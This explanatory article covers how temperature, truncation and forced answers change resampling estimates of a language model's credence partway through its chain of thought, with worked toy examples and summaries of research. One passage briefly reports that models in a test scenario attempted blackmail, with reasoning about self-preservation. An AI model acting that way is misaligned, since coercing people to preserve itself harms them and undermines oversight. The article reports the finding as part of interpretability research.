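# How temperature and other sampling settings change estimates of what a language model believes partway through its reasoning

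## Estimating a credence by resampling from unfinished reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Partway through that passage, the answer is often still undecided, so a model restarted several times from the same point may reach different answers. Researchers use this variation to estimate the model's credence in each answer, meaning its degree of belief, as a probability between 0 and 1. They cut the reasoning off at a chosen point, let the model finish it many times, and count the final answers. If 67 runs out of 100 end in answer Y, the estimate for Y is 0.67.

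The counts depend on settings, such as temperature, that control how each token is randomly chosen. These settings are part of the software that runs the model, so a user can change them without changing the model. In the example below, one such change lowers the estimate for Y from 0.67 to 0.

### From token probabilities to answer probabilities

At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

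Studies of unfinished reasoning start from a single chain of reasoning, the base trace. A prefix is the question plus the base trace up to a chosen cut. A rollout is one sampled continuation of the prefix, ending in a final answer.

Every possible continuation has a probability, and every continuation ends somewhere. Adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that end in the same answer gives that answer's share, and the shares of all the answers together form the answer distribution:

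P(answer A | prefix) = Σ P(continuation | prefix), summed over all continuations that end in A

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity this way and tracks it across successive prefixes of a base trace. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the same sum for complete reasoning traces because many different derivations can support one answer, so an answer can be probable even when no single derivation is.

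To illustrate the sum, suppose the next token after some prefix is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the model answers X with probability 0.55 and Y with probability 0.45. After *b*, it always answers Y, so there are only three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then X | 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.33 |
| *a*, then Y | 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.27 |
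| *b*, then Y | 0.4 × 1 | 0.40 |

The answer distribution is 0.33 for X and 0.67 for Y, even though most runs begin with *a*, which favours X.

Nobody can write out such a table for a real prefix. Two plausible tokens at each of 100 steps would already give about 10^30 continuations, and reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) describe the continuations as a tree that branches at every token and call the full tree intractable. But sampling a modest number of random paths through the tree is enough to estimate the total probability of the paths leading to each answer.

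### Estimating the distribution by counting

The estimator is a proportion. After N independent rollouts from the same prefix,

estimated share of A = (number of rollouts that end in A) / N

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use 16 rollouts per prefix, so their estimates move in steps of one sixteenth. Some scatter is unavoidable. In the toy case, 100 rollouts will produce X about 33 times, give or take five. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found in *Forking Fast* that the scatter in real resampling data closely matches that of independent draws from a fixed distribution and shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts.

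Every rollout should get equal weight. Likely continuations already appear more often among the draws, so weighting each draw by its probability would count that probability twice. In the toy case, this mistake would lower the expected share of X from 0.33 to about 0.32, and the distortion can be much larger with longer chains and more uneven probabilities.

Some rollouts give no usable answer, either because they hit the length limit or because a program cannot extract a reply from their text. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, who cap generation at 600 tokens, keep these null answers as a separate category in the distribution. If 100 rollouts give 30 X, 60 Y and 10 null answers, the share of X is 0.30 with the null answers included and 0.33 without them. Excluding them means assuming that those rollouts would have split between X and Y in the same proportion as the rest. This assumption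 is doubtful when the length limit caused the null answers, because those rollouts are the long ones.

Counting also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Multiple-choice letters can be compared directly, and a short program can remove formatting differences between numbers. Open-ended answers are harder, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) grouped answers that share a meaning and added up the probabilities within each group. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) test for shared meaning by two-way entailment, using a second language model to judge whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Each new answer joins the first group whose representative it matches, or starts a new group. One version of their method estimates each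 group's probability as the fraction of sampled answers in it, which is the counting estimator.

Other studies group answers differently. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a judge model to decide which answers to a forecasting question are equivalent, and measures consistency as the share of rollouts in the largest group. Instead of testing for entailment, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses an encoder to turn each answer, together with its question, into a vector, and groups answers whose vectors are close together.

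Any of these rules can group answers wrongly, and an error in grouping becomes an error in the estimated credence. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of a television service for which some sampled answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Their procedure put the two in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers agreed. A coarser rule can merge answers that conflict. No grouping rule can recover meanings that are missing from the sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that samples of around ten answers often miss some meanings, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

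### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

So far the software has drawn each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, but software seldom does this by default. The sampler is the full rule for drawing tokens, including temperature, any truncation, the order in which the two apply, repetition penalties, and the length limit.

Temperature, written T, divides the logits before the softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

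p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. The formula raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2 to 1 at T = 2.

As T falls towards 0, the ratios grow without limit, until the most probable token has all the probability. This limit is greedy decoding, which takes the top token at every step and so always produces the same text. In the toy case it takes *a* over *b*, then X over Y, so it returns X on every run, although X has only a one-in-three share at T = 1. The most probable answer is Y, and the most probable continuation is *b* followed by Y, with probability 0.40 compared with 0.33 for the greedy path. Greedy decoding misses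 both because it chooses each token without considering where the alternatives lead.

Truncation removes low-probability tokens before each draw and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
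- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 0.5, the cut falls at 0.05.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They observed that text sampled from a model's full distribution tended to become incoherent, and they blamed tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens that together carry too much probability. They preferred top-p to top-k because the number of reasonable next tokens varies, so a fixed k cuts off good candidates where there are many and admits bad ones where there are few. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Both methods were designed to produce better text rather than to measure what a model believes.

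An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows how temperature and truncation interact. A model is completing a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent and "sunlight" 1.3 per cent. At T = 3 these fall to 34.4 per cent and rise to 8.1 per cent respectively, with the rest spread over many other words. Adding top-p raises "light" only to 38.2 per cent, while adding min-p removes all but the two leading words, leaving them at 80.9 and 19.1 per cent. In each case the truncation rule is applied after temperature has changed the probabilities, which is the usual order. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a typical sampler as applying temperature, then top-k, then top-p.

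Sampling at T = 1 with no truncation and no penalties leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The resulting untruncated T = 1 distribution gives X 0.33 and Y 0.67 in the toy case. Any other sampler defines a different answer distribution for the same model and prefix, and counting rollouts estimates the distribution for the sampler used.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had already sampled completions from the middle of a solution to score its individual steps. In December 2024, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used resampling in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to track a model's uncertainty from one token to the next, and called the method Forking Paths Analysis. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a base trace for each question. At each token of the trace, they considered the alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent, sampled 30 continuations after each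 one, and weighted the resulting answers by the alternative's probability. In the toy case, this means 30 rollouts after *a* and 30 after *b*. If 17 of the first 30 end in X, the estimate for X is 0.6 × 17/30, or 0.34. The procedure estimates the same distribution as plain counting, apart from the rare tokens it skips, but it uses about a million tokens for each base trace.

Resampling throughout a trace can be worth the compute because it shows when the answer was still open. In one example, the question depended on identifying an American actress born on a particular day in 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the trace, the leading answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At the next token the model wrote "Mia", the start of the name Mia Sara, and nearly all the probability moved to that wrong answer. An estimate made only at the end of the trace would have shown near-certainty.

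Bigelow and colleagues also interpreted the certainty of the output as "the degree of an LLM's belief". They distinguished this from work on calibration, which concerns how closely stated or estimated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. On their interpretation, an estimate of 0.67 describes the model's state at that prefix, whether or not answers with such an estimate are correct two-thirds of the time.

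*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, June 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, working with sentences instead of tokens. They took 20 reasoning traces by a 14-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems and drew 100 rollouts at each sentence to find the sentences that most changed the answers. In a plain-language account of the work, Bogdan and Macar explain that fixing a trace up to some sentence defines a distribution over everything that could follow, and that the original chain is a single sample from it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Thought Branches*, where they argued that a single chain is inadequate evidence about why a model acted as it did. When they resampled reasoning that led models to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, even though they seemed revealing.

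*Thought Anchors* compares resampling with the forced answer, an older measurement that requires less computation. The experimenter stops the reasoning at the prefix and makes the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues appended a phrase that introduces the final answer, and repeated this 100 times at each sentence. *STEP* (2026) appends "Final Answer:" and reads the next-token probabilities of the candidate answers directly, without rollouts. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models typically also need a special token that closes the thinking passage.

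A forced answer and a set of rollouts can disagree about the same prefix without either being wrong. One problem in *Thought Anchors* asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero does not count. A model forced to answer at that point would most likely give 20, while a model left to run may go on to convert the number to decimal, find the discrepancy and finish with 19. Bogdan and colleagues raise a general objection to forced answers. If the model reliably produces a necessary step late in its reasoning, forced answers stay poor at every earlier sentence and hide the contribution of the sentences that led to that step. Rollouts include the reasoning still to come, so they estimate where the model will end up rather than what it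 would answer now. Either estimate could reasonably be called a credence.

Rollouts add a complication because the sampler chooses every token of the remaining reasoning. Published studies have drawn rollouts at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, some with truncation and some without. For the toy prefix, untruncated sampling at T = 1 gives X a probability of 0.33 and greedy decoding gives it a probability of 1, even though the model and the prefix are the same. Both figures are correct for the sampler that produced them. Treating one as the model's degree of belief in X requires a reason to attribute that probability to the model and the other to the sampler.

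## Deciding which distribution the estimate should describe

In philosophy, a credence is usually a mental state, a degree of confidence in a proposition that helps explain, together with a person's desires, what the person does. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that most researchers who report a model's confidence mean it in this literal sense, rather than as something weaker, such as a fact about the model's output. Many such studies aim to make models honest, and an honest model has to report the confidence it actually has. Good calibration would not be enough, because a model could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person.

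If a claim about a model's credence is read literally, it is true or false, and using the wrong sampler can make it false. In the toy example, X has a share of 0.33 at T = 1 and 1 under greedy decoding. Forcing an answer before the model writes *a* or *b* could give a third number, since the example doesn't specify what the model would say at that point. One could argue that any of these numbers is the model's credence in X, or that none of them is.

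### The untruncated T = 1 distribution

The case for T = 1 comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The log loss on each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a passage continues with *a* 60 per cent of the time and with *b* otherwise. A model that gives *a* a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673. Applying T = 0.5 would raise the probability of *a* to 0.69 and the loss to 0.692. Greedy decoding gives *b* zero probability, so its loss would be infinite. Pretraining therefore tends to make the T = 1 probabilities accurate, and using any other temperature moves them away from the values that pretraining favours.

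Keeling and Street reach the same setting by a different argument. They reason that if a model has credences, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) presumably encode them. The user, not the weights, determines the temperature, so it can distort any information the answers carry about those credences. Truncation can distort it too, because a top-p close to 0 would make almost any model answer consistently, however unsure it was. Both distortions disappear when T has its training value, typically 1, and top-p is 1, which truncates nothing.

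*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) offers some support for treating temperature as external. When asked to estimate its own sampling temperature, a Gemini model usually failed to recognise that it had one. This is weak evidence, since people are also unaware of much that goes on in their own minds.

Even with the distortions removed, a model's answer frequencies may not reflect its beliefs. Keeling and Street concede that they know of no positive reason why answer frequencies should track credences. A person who is 95 per cent sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* does not name someone else one time in twenty. Yet when a model names him in 95 trials out of 100, the usual inference is that its credence is about 0.95.

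In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) explain how the frequencies can differ from the belief. Pretraining estimates how people write, and how often people mention something doesn't match how often it happens. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for instance, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow. So a model could fit its training text perfectly and still give wrong probabilities about the world.

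Their second argument is that how often a good predictor gives an answer can differ from its credence in that answer. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts heads will be right on 70 per cent of tosses, while one that predicts heads on a random 70 per cent of tosses and tails on the rest will be right on only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The better predictor says "heads" every time, so its credence of 0.7 would show up as an answer share of 1.

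Later stages of training push models towards this kind of prediction. Wagner and Abend point out that reward-based training scores single responses rather than whole distributions, so a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best response. Developers limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution. The T = 1 shares of a reasoning model are then a compromise between matching text and scoring well, and the log-loss argument no longer fully applies to them. If T = 1 is preferred because it was the training temperature, the same reasoning might also favour whatever sampler the reward-based stage used, which need not be T = 1 without truncation.

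### The sampler in deployment

If a company runs a model at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, an estimate meant to predict the model's answers should describe the distribution under those settings rather than the one at T = 1. In the toy case, someone who expected a greedy system to answer X a third of the time would be wrong about most of its answers.

A philosophical argument also supports estimating belief under the deployed sampler. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) states that choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". If so, each combination of network and sampler is a separate system, and there is no single model whose credence the sampler distorts. This view fits interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind which holds that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that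 it is rational and has that belief. A deployed system's actions depend on its sampler, so on this theory its beliefs can too.

The problem with this position is clearest under greedy decoding, which gives every prefix a single answer with a share of 1. A model that prefers one token to another by 51 to 49 would count as just as certain as a model that prefers it by 99 to 1. An engineer could also make a model count as certain of everything by setting the temperature to 0, without giving it any new evidence, and few people would call that a change of belief.

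Interpretationism does not really support counting answers, either, because an answer is only one kind of action. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the theory on a wider range of actions. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected three probability reports and 13 decisions from a model, with decisions such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then assumed that one hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 outputs, inferred it from some of them, and used it to predict the rest.

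For highly capable models, the inferred number put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

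An interpretationist can attribute partial confidence in an answer to a system that gives that answer every time. A system using greedy decoding might always answer X, yet state a probability of 60 per cent and refuse a bet at long odds, and an interpretationist would take all of this into account. But Smolin and Wilder sampled every response at T = 1, so their results don't show whether the inferred belief would stay the same at another temperature.

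### The forced answer

Someone halfway through a long sum may not know the answer yet but expect to know it in five minutes. Rollouts let the model continue reasoning before it answers, so a researcher who wants its credence at the prefix has a reason to prefer the answer it gives when forced to answer there.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the question. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to an instance (a model together with a particular text) as well as to the model's weights. The experiment supports the idea that a belief exists at a prefix and that a researcher can ask about it there, although stated probabilities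 are not forced answers.

Forcing an answer greatly reduces the effect of sampling settings but does not remove it. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at T = 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. The temperature applies to one token instead of thousands, but someone still has to choose it. The coin argument also applies here, since a model trained to give its best guess should give it whether or not it has finished reasoning.

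Forced answers also raise a problem about wording. Keeling and Street consider a model asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Adding up the probabilities of "Yes" and its synonyms leaves out tokens such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the question. If "Yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence. Multiple-choice letters avoid this problem by leaving the model no room to hedge. Keeling and Street also point out that two questions with the same meaning can produce different probabilities, which multiple-choice letters do not solve.

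Stopping the model is also an intervention, because it puts the model in a position that its own reasoning might never have reached. A model trained to think at length may also answer poorly when it is stopped early. A later section covers experiments on how much forced answers and rollouts differ in practice.

### The case that no setting gives a credence

Resampling studies differ in how much they claim. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call the answer distribution the model's "predictive distribution". In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues define uncertainty as how likely a model is to pick one answer over another. Both descriptions are about how a model tends to answer, and they apply even if it has no beliefs.

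Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, identify the extra assumption needed to infer a credence from a disposition. A credence of 0.67 in Y expresses uncertainty about the world, whereas an answer share of 0.67 comes from a random number generator choosing among tokens. Treating the two as equal assumes that the distribution of sampled answers at the chosen temperature matches the model's credences, which the paper calls sampling faithfulness. The paper describes this as the premise, usually unstated, of research that infers uncertainty from repeated sampling.

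Matta and colleagues also tested whether sampled shares behave as coherent credences would. Their main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model at T = 0.5, with 16 rollouts per question, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. For two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", they compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after the prompt had supplied the correct answer to the first. Supplying that answer should make the question easier, but confidence fell on 31 per cent of questions. They accept that this could happen because the model's credences are incoherent or because the shares don't reflect those credences. In either case, they argue, the shares can't be used as coherent probabilities.

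The 31 per cent figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Quentin Tarantino, rather than David Fincher, directed *Fight Club*. It could be sure where Tarantino was born but unsure where Fincher was, so its confidence would fall when the prompt named Fincher. A coherent person with the same false belief would respond the same way. With only sixteen rollouts, some reversals would also occur by chance. However, the distinction between shares and credences does not depend on this test, and none of the arguments for a particular sampler removes it.

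A more radical view is that language models have no beliefs about the world for any sampler to reveal. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training consists entirely of predicting tokens, so if models have implicit beliefs at all, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a share of 0.67 for Y would at most reflect a belief about which words tend to come next. That description of training fits pretraining better than training that rewards correct answers, and even a model trained only to predict tokens might learn facts about the world as a means of doing so.

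Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They note that researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to read a model's internal activity and tell better than chance whether the statement it is processing is true. This suggests that models carry information about truth, but it doesn't show that the information takes the form of belief, since desires that happened to correlate with the truth would produce the same result. Representing a statement as true or false is also different from having a degree of confidence in it.

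Whether language models have mental states such as beliefs is still debated. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish inflationists, who hold that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are true, from deflationists, who are more sceptical. They also criticise arguments that aim to debunk such attributions. Smolin and Wilder's results support the inflationist view if predictive success is enough for belief. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

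### Coherence holds for every shared sampler

One property of rational beliefs might seem to settle which distribution the estimate should describe. A rational agent cannot predict which way its beliefs will change next, because it would already have accounted for whatever made the change predictable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) calls this the martingale property. For example, a person who is 60 per cent sure today and expects to be 80 per cent sure tomorrow should already be 80 per cent sure.

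The corresponding test for a chain of reasoning compares the current share of an answer with its expected share one token later. Let s be any sampler, and use it both to extend the base trace and to draw the rollouts. The law of total probability then gives

P_s(A | prefix) = Σ_v s(v | prefix) × P_s(A | prefix followed by v), summed over all tokens v

The left side is the current share of answer A. The right side is the average of its possible next shares, each weighted by the chance that the sampler picks the token leading to it. The two are always equal. In the toy case at T = 1, the share of X moves to 0.55 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.33, exactly where it started. Other samplers give different shares and pass the same test:

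| Sampler for trace and rollouts | Chance of *a* | Share of X after *a* | Current share of X | Expected next share of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every sampler therefore passes this test of coherence. Passing is not evidence of rationality, since a network with random weights would also pass.

Measures of belief that do not come from counting rollouts often fail the test. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second language model read each step of a model's reasoning and rate how strongly the text expressed a belief, from 0 to 1. They then measured how well the current rating predicted the next change in the rating. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt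 and subject had positive scores. The three exceptions all occurred when models judged academic papers and were told to stick to their initial view.

This result is consistent with the law of total probability. He and colleagues measured the confidence expressed in the text, and no identity requires a judge's rating of that confidence at one step to equal its average rating at the next. A model's answer shares could satisfy the martingale property exactly while its text expressed steadily more confidence.

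Forced answers can also be incoherent. In the binary-digits problem from *Thought Anchors*, for example, a model's immediate answers might move predictably from 20 to 19. An ideal reasoner's credences would not move predictably, but people also change their minds in predictable ways and still have beliefs. A failed coherence test can therefore show that a forced-answer estimate is not fully rational, but not that the rollout estimate is a better measure of what the model believes.

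*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to answers that a model generates one after another. If the property holds, the model's belief settles to a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief. The limit along a single chain of reasoning is of little use, because by the end all the probability lies on the answer the chain has reached.

### Mixed samplers and selected traces

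The equality no longer holds when the base trace and the rollouts use different samplers. Suppose an experimenter generates the base trace greedily and draws rollouts at T = 1. The greedy trace is *a* followed by X, so the estimates for X are 0.33 at the start, 0.55 after *a*, and 1 at the end. Each estimate is the correct T = 1 share for its prefix, but the rise is predictable before the trace begins and comes entirely from the experimenter's choice of trace.

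If b is the sampler for the base trace and r is the sampler for the rollouts, the expected change at the next token is

Σ_v [b(v | prefix) − r(v | prefix)] × P_r(A | prefix followed by v)

With a greedy base trace, the drift is (1 − 0.6) × 0.55, or 0.22. A base trace at T = 0.5 would pick *a* with probability 0.69, raising the expected next share of X to 0.38, a drift of 0.05. The drift is zero if the two samplers match or if the next token has no effect on the answer. It can also be negative, when the base sampler favours tokens that lead away from A.

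In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues combine samplers in this way, generating each base path greedily and sampling the continuations at T = 1. They want to track the answer distribution along a given path with far fewer rollouts, and a greedy path suits this because each estimate describes its own prefix. Averaging such paths over many questions would not be a sound way to show that reasoning makes models more confident in the answers they initially favoured, because some of any increase would come from always following the most probable token.

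Less visible settings can have the same effect. If every rollout may generate up to 32,000 new tokens, reasoning continued from a late prefix can run longer in total than reasoning from the start, and the share of correct answers may rise for that reason alone. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, avoid this by subtracting the prefix length from the limit. Similarly, if a repetition penalty ignores tokens in the prefix, the sampler changes each time the experimenter moves the cut.

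Selecting traces by how they end creates a drift even when the samplers match. Bachmann and colleagues study the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, which they call the potential. They prove that along traces that end correctly, the potential rises or stays level on average at every token. They interpret this as the gradual accumulation of evidence. But the proof uses no property of correct answers beyond the fact that the selected traces end in them. For any answer A with current share f, the expected next share among traces that will end in A is

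f + (variance of the next share) / f

The second term is never negative. In the toy case, the variance of the next share of X is 0.0726, and dividing it by 0.33 gives an expected rise of 0.22, from 0.33 to 0.55. Among the traces that end in Y, the expected share of Y also rises, from 0.67 to 0.78 and then to 1. If X is the correct answer, support for the wrong answer Y therefore rises just as reliably along the traces that end in Y. Averaged over all traces, the two effects cancel.

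The theorem also applies only to the average. Bachmann and colleagues tested models on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and classed 15 to 45 per cent of correct traces as monotonic, depending on the model. Sharp falls were common in some models, often where the reasoning went off on an unhelpful tangent. These rises and falls give information about particular steps that the average trend omits.

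Sampling noise can produce an apparent trend in the opposite direction. If an estimate is too high by chance at one prefix, fresh rollouts at the next prefix will probably give a lower one. A regression of each change on the preceding estimate therefore tends to have a negative slope even when the true shares do not drift. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* handles this noise by replacing the noisy estimate with an instrument, a stand-in that does not share its error. The instrument is the belief from an earlier step.

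### Matching the target to the purpose

Since coherence cannot pick a sampler and the philosophical arguments remain unsettled, the choice has to follow from what the estimate is for.

Rollouts meant to predict what a deployed model will answer should use all of that model's sampling settings, including truncation, penalties and the length limit. At low temperatures, the resulting forecast of behaviour may be nearly certain where the network's own probabilities are close to even.

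An estimate meant to describe the network's output should target the untruncated T = 1 distribution. This is also the best default for a study with no particular deployment in mind, because it leaves the probabilities the model computes unchanged. A researcher who wants to call this distribution a credence has to defend sampling faithfulness separately, for example by showing that the shares agree with the model's stated probabilities and with the bets it accepts.

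An estimate of what the model would say if it had to stop now should describe the distribution of its forced answers at a stated temperature, with a rule for handling hedged replies.

Comparing prefixes requires using the same sampler for all rollouts. T = 1 is again a sensible choice, since greedy rollouts would hide any change too small to alter the single answer they produce. If the aim is to find which step of a particular trace changed the answer distribution, the trace can come from any source, including a greedy run or another model. Testing whether reasoning tends to raise or lower support for an answer is more restrictive, because the base traces must come from the same sampler as the rollouts and the analysis must include every trace, whatever answer it reached.

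## How temperature changes the answer shares across a chain of reasoning

Temperature acts on tokens, so its effect on an answer's share depends on the tokens along every path to that answer. Lowering the temperature can even reduce the leading answer's share, as in the toy example, where it moves probability from Y, the leading answer at T = 1, towards X.

### The probability of a path

Applying temperature to the logits is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. This sum is the normaliser, Z:

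Z(text so far) = Σ_v p(v | text so far)^(1/T), summed over all tokens v

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole continuation, or path. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, use an equivalent formula:

P_T(path) = p(path)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

Here p(path) is the path's probability at T = 1, and Z_k is the normaliser at the path's k-th token. Answer shares are still sums over paths, with P_T in place of p.

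At T = 1 every normaliser Z equals 1, so drawing one token at a time gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. At lower temperatures the normalisers differ from path to path. Z stays close to 1 where the model is nearly sure of the next token and is small where many tokens are plausible. Because the formula divides by Z, it boosts paths through uncertain points more than paths through predictable text.

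At T = 0.5 the sampler squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares. In the toy example this normaliser is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the first token, 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 after *a*, and 1 after *b*, where only Y can follow.

| Continuation | Probability at T = 1 | Squared | Product of normalisers | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then X | 0.33 | 0.1089 | 0.2626 | 0.415 |
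| *a*, then Y | 0.27 | 0.0729 | 0.2626 | 0.278 |
| *b*, then Y | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.52 | 0.308 |

The share of X is 0.33 at T = 1, 0.386 at T = 0.6 and 0.415 at T = 0.5. X and Y have equal shares at about T = 0.33. Below that, X leads, and its share approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Someone who used the leading answer's share as the model's confidence would therefore see it fall from 0.67 to 0.5 as T dropped from 1 to about 0.33, then rise toward 1 with X in the lead instead of Y.

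The dip and the change of leader can happen only when the model makes more than one choice. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that lowering the temperature of a single distribution preserves the ranking of the options and makes the distribution more concentrated by most reasonable measures. They also show that lowering the temperature token by token does not always make the distribution over whole texts more concentrated. In their two-token example, the first choice is nearly even, 0.51 to 0.49. The slightly likelier token leads to another nearly even choice, while the other token leads to a nearly certain one. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more likely to take the branch with the less certain second choice. As the temperature drops, the entropy of the two-token text, a measure of its unpredictability, falls until T is about 0.5, rises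 until T is about 0.1, and then falls again. The rise is only about 2 per cent, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much such effects matter in real language models.

### Three meanings of "T = 0.5"

"Sampling the answers at T = 0.5" could describe three different calculations:

- Per-token temperature, which ordinary samplers use, sharpens and normalises the distribution at every token.
- Per-sequence temperature raises the probability of each complete path to the power 1/T and normalises once, over all paths. Researchers call the result the power distribution and usually write the exponent as α, so α = 2 corresponds to T = 0.5.
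- Per-answer temperature first adds up the paths that end in each answer, then raises the totals to the power 1/T and normalises over the answers.

In the toy example at T = 0.5, per-sequence temperature gives X a share of 0.1089 / (0.1089 + 0.0729 + 0.16) = 0.319, and per-answer temperature gives it a share of 0.33² / (0.33² + 0.67²) = 0.195.

| T | Share of X, per token | Share of X, per sequence | Share of X, per answer |
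|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| 0.6 | 0.386 | 0.323 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.319 | 0.195 |
| 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.293 | 0.086 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As T approaches 0, sampling concentrates on the greedy path under per-token temperature, the most probable path under per-sequence temperature, and the most probable answer under per-answer temperature. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* calls the per-answer version marginal sharpening and describes it as a soft form of majority voting. Only this version always preserves the ranking of the answers, because it applies temperature directly to their probabilities.

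Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call per-token temperature "myopic" because it rescales the next token's probabilities without considering the text that may follow. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference between per-token and per-sequence temperature to how often each one normalises the probabilities.

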